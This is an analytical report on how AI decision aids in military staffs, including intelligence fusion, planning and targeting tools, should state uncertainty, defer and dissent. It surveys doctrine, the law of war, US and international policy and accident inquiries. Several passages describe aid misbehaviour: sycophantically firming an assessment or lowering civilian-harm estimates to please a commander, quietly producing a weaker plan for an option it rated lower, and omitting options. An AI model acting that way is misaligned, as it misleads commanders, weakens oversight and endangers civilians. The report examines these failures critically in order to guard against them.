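# How AI decision aids in military staffs should state uncertainty, defer and dissent

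## Staff work and the decisions AI tools now support

An AI decision aid is software that informs or recommends while a person decides. Military writers mostly call it an AI decision support system, or AI-DSS. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support software to the 1970s. Early versions ran on hand-built decision trees, whereas developers now train the software on large amounts of data. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces used AI tools in the 2026 war on Iran to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages, in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 targets.

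A human commander still officially makes the decision, but much of what the commander knows by then has passed through software. How that software should behave when its evidence is thin, or when its output conflicts with the commander's view, depends on the staff work it supports.

A staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare options and write orders for a commander. In a US joint headquarters, which combines several services, numbered directorates divide the work: the J-2 handles intelligence, the J-3 operations, the J-4 supply and the J-5 longer-term planning. A J-9 section, where there is one, advises on the protection of civilians, and a military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may use force). The commander sets the purpose and priorities at the start and chooses an option at the end. The staff does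 most of the thinking in between, and part of its job is to tell the commander what is unknown.

### The planning process

US Army staffs plan by a fixed routine, the military decision-making process. An older Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, sets it out in seven steps, and a newer planning manual, FM 5-0, now covers it.

Planning begins with receipt of the mission, when an order arrives from a higher headquarters and the staff warns subordinate units that work is coming. The next step is mission analysis, which Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe as an assessment of the environment, the objectives, the constraints and the available resources. At the same time, analysts carry out intelligence preparation of the battlefield, in which they study the ground, then the enemy's capabilities, and finally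 forecast what the enemy is most likely to do. Every later step depends on that forecast. Park and colleagues warn that a maneuver plan built on a wrong forecast may fail and put troops at greater risk.

In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a planning chart from the Marine Corps Association, includes two tests that matter for software. Each option must address all the tasks, and the options must differ from each other, because three versions of the same attack don't give the commander a real choice.

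The staff then analyzes each option in a war game, playing it through against the enemy's probable reactions. The staff works from a sketch and a written account of the option, its own estimates and the commander's criteria for judging. The game produces better estimates and a set of "branches and sequels", meaning planned departures in case events change and planned follow-on operations. The staff next compares the options against the criteria. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order.

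In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates are useful for comparing options but is wary of where the figures come from. In Vietnam, American units exaggerated enemy dead to please their superiors, and Douglas Kinnard later reported that only 2 percent of American commanders had thought the body count an effective measure of success. An aid that scored options from counts like those would inherit the exaggeration and present it with false precision.

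### The targeting cycle

US military doctrine divides the process of deciding what to strike into six phases, some of which can run at the same time (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *Joint Publication 3-60*, 2018). That edition is no longer the latest. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Defense Department approved a revision in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets.

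In phase 1, the commander states objectives and issues guidance, including priorities and the criteria for identifying a target. In phase 2, target development, analysts work out which parts an enemy system, such as an air defense network, depends on. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, and a board validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. The staff drafts one prioritized list from the nominations.

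Phase 3, capabilities analysis, matches weapons to targets and estimates the effects, including civilian harm. Where a strike might kill or injure noncombatants, the doctrine rules out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list, and planners assign forces. In phase 5 units plan and carry out the missions, while the staff checks that each target still matters and is at the location recorded in the folder. Phase 6 is an assessment of what the strikes achieved, which informs the next round of targeting.

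The planning cycle for air strikes takes 72 hours, including about 24 for developing and prioritizing targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that staffs have recently done most of that stage in spreadsheets and slides that are hard to keep current. For targets that turn up during the current day, staffs use a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigor there but accept less detail.

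### A building on an old list

One example can raise most of the questions about how an aid should behave. Suppose a staff is preparing a target list that includes a building analysts identified years ago as an enemy command post. The folder looks complete, but some recent satellite images and a few newer reports don't settle whether the building is still a command post.

Under the doctrine, a new headquarters could inherit such an entry. Regional commands maintain target databases in peacetime and can pass lists and folders to the headquarters when operations begin, so the officers who use an entry may never have met the people who wrote it. Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterization or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies. An old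 entry is therefore rechecked mainly if somebody notices its age, or if the phase 5 check catches it, when much less time remains.

Both mistakes can kill people. A strike kills patients if the enemy has left and a clinic has moved in, while sparing a working command post lets the enemy keep directing attacks. According to a Pentagon manual on target development, a failure of due diligence can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies, as Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016).

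### Three kinds of aid

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) by six functions. It ingests data, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge base and connects directly to other military systems. Large products such as the US military's Maven Smart System perform all six. When considering how aids should behave, it is more useful to sort them by what they give the staff.

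| Kind of aid | Where it enters | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fusion | Mission analysis; target development; finding and tracking targets; combat assessment | Imagery, radar, intercepted messages, intelligence reports, social media | Detected objects, alerts, a combined picture, written assessments |
| Planning of courses of action | Developing, analyzing and comparing options; writing the order | The mission, the commander's guidance, friendly forces, terrain, the forecast of enemy action | Options, war-game results, comparisons, draft orders |
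| Targeting recommendations | Target development; capabilities analysis; assignment of forces | Target folders, fused intelligence, priorities, available weapons and aircraft | Candidate targets, ranked lists, pairings of weapons with targets |

Palantir's MetaConstellation belongs in the first row. It draws on satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and other feeds, and the company advertises user-defined alerts and a plain-English query box. COA-GPT, an experimental system that Gallitelli examines, belongs in the second row. Lavender, an Israeli system, is the best-known example of the third. According to reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, it gives individual people a risk score and ranks them for possible attack.

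The boundary between fusion and targeting matters more morally than technically. Wood and colleagues point out that an intelligence aid and a targeting aid can make the same mistake, equally badly. But a targeting aid lets people offload the choice of who might die. For the old building, a fusion aid might report vehicles in the yard, and a targeting aid might put the address fourth on a list. The second output is much closer to a strike, though it may rest on no more evidence than the first.

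These products use different techniques, which fail in different ways. A computer-vision detector attaches a label and a score to part of an image. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, or mislabel something that resembles its training examples. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University center that also published *Beyond Targeting*, warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, which for a detector could mean snow, smoke or an unfamiliar style of building. An image also cannot directly show that a site is a command post, because that depends on what people do indoors, and a camera records only external signs such as antennas and trucks.

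A ranking algorithm scores each candidate on chosen features and sorts the candidates by score. Some candidate always ranks first, even when none deserves attention, and the order alone doesn't show whether the top two were nearly tied. The features can also be poor proxies for what the ranking is meant to find. Lavender's features reportedly include frequent changes of residence, which one would also expect of a family fleeing bombardment.

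A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. CSET warns of confident false statements, invented justifications and a tendency to make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. A summary can also mislead by leaving out the only sentence in a ten-page report that expresses doubt.

Uncertainty can disappear when these techniques work in a chain, even if no single step contains a gross error. For example, a detector finds shapes like antennas on a building's roof, with a middling confidence score. A ranking algorithm uses that score to rank the building fourth. A language model then describes the building as an active, high-priority command post. Such chains are close to being used. A Defense Department official said in March 2026 that the military might have generative AI rank lists of targets for humans to vet, according to *Pentagon nears use of untested AI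 in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project.

### Terms for what people and aids do

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts the label "command post" although the newest photograph shows a playground. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, as when a watch officer overlooks a convoy on the screen because no alert sounded. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a logistics planner might see one bad fuel forecast and ignore the aid from then on, even though its forecasts are better than a human's.

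An aid is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If it rates 100 bridges as 70 percent likely to bear a tank, about 70 of them should. A calibrated aid can still be unhelpful. If 70 percent of the bridges in a region would bear a tank, an aid that answers "70 percent" for every bridge is calibrated but does not help staff choose a route.

Four more terms describe what an aid does when a plain answer may not be right. In a hand-back, the aid declines to answer and passes the question to a person with an explanation, for example that the latest image of the building is too old to judge by and an analyst should request another. Deference means supporting the commander's decision even though the aid's own assessment differs. For example, an aid that rated the northern route higher still drafts the order for the southern one, and does so properly. Dissent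 means openly stating disagreement, with reasons, while leaving the decision with whoever held it. An aid might dissent by noting on the target list that the evidence for the building is out of date. Refusal means openly declining a task, such as writing in the folder that somebody confirmed the target last week when nobody did.

Under the last two definitions, an aid must dissent or refuse openly. If it silently produced a weaker plan for a route it had rated lower, it would be doing neither, and the commander would have no way of knowing. An aid can both dissent and defer by recording its objection and then doing the work. A detector can withhold a label when its score is low, which is a crude hand-back, but it cannot argue. Questions about dissent therefore arise mostly for aids that staff use through a language model.

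### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people who rely on them intend. For a decision aid, this goes beyond software quality because a staff needs more than accurate answers. It also needs to know which answers to check, and it needs the choice to stay open until the commander makes it.

Suppose an aid judges listed buildings correctly nearly all the time, and most of its mistakes are among the oldest entries. If it reports every judgment with the same confidence, the staff can't tell which ones to check in the few hours they have. An equally accurate aid that flagged the old entries as doubtful would get the same mark on a test that counted only right and wrong answers.

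An AI aid's agreement can mislead a staff when it comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to want. If the commander remarks that a building is surely still in use, a sycophantic aid may give a firmer assessment than it did before. The staff then appears to have two separate opinions that agree, although the aid's added confidence came only from the commander's remark.

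The hardest failure to notice is when a planning aid omits an option but states nothing false. For example, an aid might offer three sound courses of action that all begin with a strike on the building. The staff then never war-games the option of waiting a day for a new image, or compares it with the other three.

One reply is that people are responsible for all this. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET's recommendations are mostly of this kind: commanders should set conditions for using an aid, operators should train and qualify on it, and units should record its failures. These measures are sensible and would be needed even if the aid worked well, but they work only on what reaches the screen. An officer can hardly consider a doubt that the software dropped two steps earlier,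 or weigh an option that it never displayed.

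## What law and military policy require of human judgment

The law of war places duties on states and on people. None of its rules mentions advisory software, so one has to infer what an aid must do from the duties of the officer who uses it. Military policy is newer and does mention AI, but most of it concerns weapons. Very few rules specify what a machine must show the person responsible for a strike beforehand, although many establish who that person is.

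### Doubt and precautions in the law of war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks in wars between states. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt that person's status. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, they must presume it is not.

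Article 57 also requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

The phrase about circumstances at the time matters most for the building on the old list. The enemy's past use of it as a command post doesn't settle whether it is a military objective today. If it is an ordinary house, the presumption in Article 52 also applies. That presumption would not cover a purpose-built bunker, but the duty to verify applies to both.

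The protocol gives no threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could reasonably believe that an object contributed to military action. Both tests concern a person's belief, and neither converts into a score. A commander who sees "0.7" beside a target still doesn't know whether the law allows the strike, partly because a detector's score is often not a probability.

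The protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but in its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law required a presumption of protection. It reversed this position in a 2023 revision, which instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

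Within a state, the duties fall not only on the commander but also on staff officers who build a target list, because they are planning an attack. Britain reads the duty to cancel more narrowly, applying it only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the strike. A decision aid has no such duty, but it can determine in practice whether a reason to cancel "becomes apparent" to those people. If a late image shows an ambulance at the door and the software files it without an alert, they won't know they have a reason to stop the strike.

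Because the law judges people on the information they had, a poor aid can lead to a strike that is lawful but wrong. An officer who studies a folder carefully and finds no reason for doubt may well have met Article 57, even if the software omitted one. A good aid can increase what the law requires of a staff, because what is feasible depends on what the staff can do in the time it has. If software can find a fresh image in a minute, one more check becomes feasible. States therefore have a legal reason to want aids that point out doubts, but the protocol does not require them to build any.

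### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on machines and the use of force is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". This requirement governs design, and it does not oblige an operator to study each target. The directive also does not require a person to approve every strike, since it permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further intervention.

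Some of the detailed rules would suit a decision aid well. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more input from the operator, which in effect hands the decision back. Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the weapon's data sources, and the armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system's capabilities. The interface must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and must give feedback on the system's status. But no rule requires a weapon to display how likely it is to have identified a target correctly.

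Whether these requirements apply to decision aids depends on the directive's definitions. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes several tasks that targeting aids perform, such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritizing selected targets. The directive would cover ranking software built into a missile battery, but apparently not the same software in a headquarters, where it supplies a list to a board that later assigns an aircraft.

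A lawyer could contest that line, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would resolve the dispute by treating the linked programs that carry a target from detection to attack, known as the software kill chain, as a weapon system in their own right.

Under the strictest procedure, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a targeting aid classed as semi-autonomous would face only the rules on testing, training, interfaces and legal review.

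### Meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons. Many campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough knowledge, time and authority for a use of force to be truly their decision. Article 36, a British non-governmental group, introduced the phrase in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the group, Roff and Moyes (2016) divided the standard into four parts: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

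The American standard of "appropriate" human judgment can require very little of it where a machine does the job better, whereas "meaningful" control always requires some minimum. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends the American wording with an example from aircraft carriers. The Navy's F/A-18 manual instructs pilots to stay out of the loop during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than even an elite pilot. The pilot remains responsible without steering. This is a good argument against equating control with manual operation, but it carries less weight for choosing targets. Engineers know the physics of a launch and everyone agrees what a successful one is, whereas the status of a building is often disputed.

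Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a philosophical account that does not depend on hands-on control either. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behavior must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

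Both conditions apply to a tool that only advises. An aid fails tracking if it still ranks the old building fourth after a clinic has moved in, because its output did not change when the reason for the strike disappeared. Lavender's reported use of address changes raises the same problem. Tracing fails if the commander signs a list without understanding it, with no way of knowing that the fourth entry depends on one middling detection score.

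The account is less useful to someone writing a contract because it does not define how much understanding is enough. In practice, "meaningful" is nearly as vague as "appropriate". Its advantage is that it identifies things a tester could check, such as whether a recommendation changes when the decisive fact changes.

### Whether decision aids fall through a gap

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the directive does not cover these aids. They attribute this gap to a flawed presumption that a tool preserves human judgment as long as it does not carry out the strike. In their view, an aid shapes the decision before a human is involved, by determining which targets appear, in what order and with what estimate of civilian harm, and time pressure makes the output hard to verify independently.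 Sycophancy could make this worse, for instance if an aid lowered its estimate of civilian deaths because an accurate one would complicate the mission.

The memo is largely right about the directive's scope, since the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Its account of the danger is more tentative. The technical failures it lists have appeared in experiments with advanced models, and it argues that they could plausibly affect operations, but it does not document a strike that went wrong in one of these ways.

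The memo proposes extending the directive to decision aids. One named person in the chain of command would answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Units would keep readable logs of the model's reasoning. Lawyers would review each aid as a "means or method of warfare", the category that Article 36 of the protocol uses for new weapons.

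The demand for review at every stage is the hardest to reconcile with how staffs now work. A campaign of 13,000 targets would need tens of thousands of reviews, and at that volume a careful check could easily become a formality. The proposals also don't require the aid to state its confidence or to object, although the imagined system in the memo shows confidence levels and sources beside each target.

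The Pentagon replies that existing rules already settle the matter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This position is legally sound, since Article 57 applies to planners whatever tools they use. Under command responsibility, commanders can also answer for subordinates' war crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI capabilities in general, not only to weapons. Under these principles, personnel should exercise appropriate judgment and care, and AI capabilities must have explicit uses and be tested.

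The same official also described Directive 3000.09 as keeping a human operator in the loop whenever forces use autonomous capabilities, but the 2023 text contains no such rule. Kahn reads the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a standard for the full spectrum of military AI. The directive applies the phrase to weapon systems, though the 2020 principles use similar language for AI generally.

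Kahn nevertheless shares much of the IAPS diagnosis, including the warning about automation bias, and thinks that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. They differ over the remedy. Kahn expects militaries to manage the risk because they have unusual control over their users, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want training, but they would add binding rules for the tool and for how staffs use it.

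The Pentagon's reply is convincing about who is responsible but much weaker as guidance on how to build an aid. Command responsibility depends on what a commander knew or should have known, so it puts little pressure on the engineer who decided the screen had no room for the date a target was last confirmed. A rule that aids must show that date for every target would add something the law of war does not already provide.

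### Orders from the White House and the Pentagon in 2026

Several American documents from 2026 could have set such a rule. The department's January strategy prioritizes speed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes how the strategy affects "Responsible AI", the department's term for putting its ethical principles into practice. Under the strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes model objectivity a primary criterion for buying.

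According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department also decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, a policy behind its dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. If vendors can no longer limit how their models are used, the department's own rules matter more.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's order on AI and national security. It requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions cover performing without failure, holding up in varied conditions, pursuing given objectives, and being open to monitoring and correction. None mentions whether a system's stated confidence is accurate,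 so an aid that always sounded certain could arguably meet all four. The memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern civil liberties and privacy, not verifying targets.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or degrade it. It does not mention models that openly decline a task. Officials could apply this clause only to remote shutdowns and unannounced changes, or they could extend it to refusals that a vendor trained into the model.

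The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The department may have issued one without releasing it, so the 2023 text is best treated as the latest public version, which may not be current.

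Gallego (2026), a US senator, had written to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum. He asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire arising from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and what staff the department had assigned to reduce civilian harm from such systems. His first question is close to the IAPS argument because he treats an aid's recommendation, like autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as a possible cause of deaths.

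The most explicit American requirement on uncertainty comes from a 2025 executive order against what the president calls "woke AI". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order requires language models bought by agencies to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". To implement the order, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on October 20 about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI.

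Taken at its word, this describes what the staff needs for the old building, where the images and reports don't agree. An aid that told a confident commander that the evidence was out of date would be complying with the order. The reach of the rule is less certain:

- It covers language models. The detector and the ranking algorithm that feed one can go on producing bare scores.
- The memo calls compliance mandatory, and its recipients include the Army, Navy and Air Force departments and US Special Operations Command. But the executive order told the White House budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and command-and-control systems. A chatbot for office work falls under the rule more clearly than a targeting aid does.
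- Enforcement relies on paperwork. Buyers must obtain enough information from the contractor to judge compliance, and offices may adapt the template language to the risk of each purchase. Harper describes no test of whether a model admits doubt at the right moments.

The order requires models to state uncertainty, and the guidance goes to military buyers, but it is unclear whether the guidance covers systems where failing to state uncertainty could get someone killed.

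### Who checks

Policy of this kind needs an office to apply it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees Responsible AI, while the services and agencies carry it out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's findings that the division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. GAO also found that a working council on Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because officials had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

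The department reported 378 uses of AI in the same month that it had three people in those posts. GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define roles and a meeting schedule for the council. These figures measure administrative capacity and do not show that any particular aid is unsafe. Individual programs may test well without central help. But it is hard to rely on general principles in place of specific rules when so few people are available to turn the principles into requirements.

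Congress has heard the opposite worry to the Pentagon's, that the human check itself is weak. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on September 16, months after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Its notice for the hearing is titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission invited witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

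That testimony is expert opinion, and some of it came from organizations that campaign for tighter rules. But Kahn, who defends the American approach, makes a very similar claim. Accident records and experiments, not hearings, are needed to show whether approval under time pressure fails, and how often. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) have since proposed what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

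### International commitments

Governments have been more willing to name automation bias in non-binding documents than in binding ones. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision aids. Endorsing states say they should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This remedy applies to users, so a state could honor the declaration by training its officers well while buying an aid that never indicates uncertainty.

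The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, concern autonomous weapons. Kahn noted in November 2025 that the draft experts were then revising also referred to automation bias. The expert group adopted a report in September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the report heavily watered down and says both countries chipped away at the text.

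The convention's review conference followed in Geneva in November. Partway through, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus. Løvold, who favors a treaty, says the wording weakened through the last night, from a "protocol" to an "instrument" and, at Russia's insistence, from "negotiate" to "elaborate". References to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the result should bind states, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

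Even a strong treaty might have done little to regulate decision aids. It would have covered weapons that select and attack targets themselves, and a state could have complied by having an officer approve a machine's list of targets.

British rules cover more than weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, applies to AI across the ministry. It makes named senior officers answerable for responsible use and requires teams to assess ethical risks over a system's life. It also puts into practice a 2022 principle that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to understand them. This principle comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to placing a duty on the aid itself. But it sets no standard of calibration, and an output can be easy to understand and still overconfident.

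Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has sought new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable ones and on those that target people, but it has not asked for a ban on decision aids. It holds that legal duties belong to humans, and that an aid should support, not replace, the judgments the law requires of them. It also warns that a faster tempo can itself endanger civilians, whereas the American documents of 2026 mostly describe speed as an advantage. This difference in priorities affects how much time an officer gets to consider a doubt that an aid has reported.

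### The texts side by side

| Text | Binding? | Uncertainty | Human review | Dissent by an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, on states that joined | Doubt counts in favor of civilian status | Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify targets | No rule |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the US Defense Department, for weapon systems | Feedback on system status; no rule on confidence | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No rule; a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop or ask the operator |
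| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes, on US national security agencies | No rule | Agencies must be able to monitor and correct systems | No rule; a clause on vendors might affect refusals |
| Procurement guidance (October 2026) | Yes, on Pentagon buyers of language models; reach into national security systems unclear | Models must acknowledge it when information is incomplete or contradictory | Not its subject | No rule, though models must answer truthfully |
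| Political Declaration (2023) | No | No specific duty to state it | Training to reduce automation bias | No rule |
| UN review conference decision (November 2026) | Status of the future instrument undecided | No agreed rule | No agreed rule | No agreed rule |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, within the UK Ministry of Defence | People must be able to understand outputs; no calibration standard | Named senior officers answer for responsible use | No rule |

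## What accident investigations found

The rules in force leave the final judgment to people. Accident inquiries are the best public record of how well people judge when software supplies the facts and time is short. Three cases involve American forces: a cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Only the Minab strike involved AI in the current sense, but in all three, people acted on information that software had helped to assemble.

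### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the tracks to the crew. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from senior officers who reviewed them.

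The flight left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, on a scheduled trip to Dubai. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away. The ship's data tapes show that over the next seven minutes the system recorded the aircraft climbing continuously, staying inside its civilian air corridor and answering the ship's electronic queries with code 6760 in Mode III. Airliners reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can too.

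The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14. The mistake began at a separate device for querying aircraft, which does not follow a moving target unless the operator adjusts it. The operator selected the airliner at takeoff and left the device set to the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It displayed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on one of the large screens the captain used. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track.

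Several people had reason to doubt the label. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a sailor checked the published flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. One officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that it was "possible COMAIR", short for commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment, but nobody else took up the point. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, two crew members thought the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and their captain judged it no threat.

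When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer on the Vincennes began calling out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air defense adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". The large screens could not show altitude in real time. Captain Rogers was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and his ship was heeling through hard turns. He had held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He decided to shoot when it was some 10 miles away, almost 13,000 feet up and still climbing, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of it.

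Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment". Once the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14, he seems to have unconsciously distorted the readings to fit. Fogarty found no negligence. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone.

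The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it would have settled the decision, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that range. Crowe still wanted the displays redesigned to separate crucial data from the rest and to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

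Aegis could not have identified the aircraft as an airliner, although some later accounts claim that it did. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large plane from a small one. Aegis held data that fit an airliner much better than a diving fighter, but the crew had to draw that inference themselves. They first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", so doubt counted against the aircraft. This default is understandable on a ship that expects an attack, but it is the opposite of the presumption that Additional Protocol I makes for people and houses.

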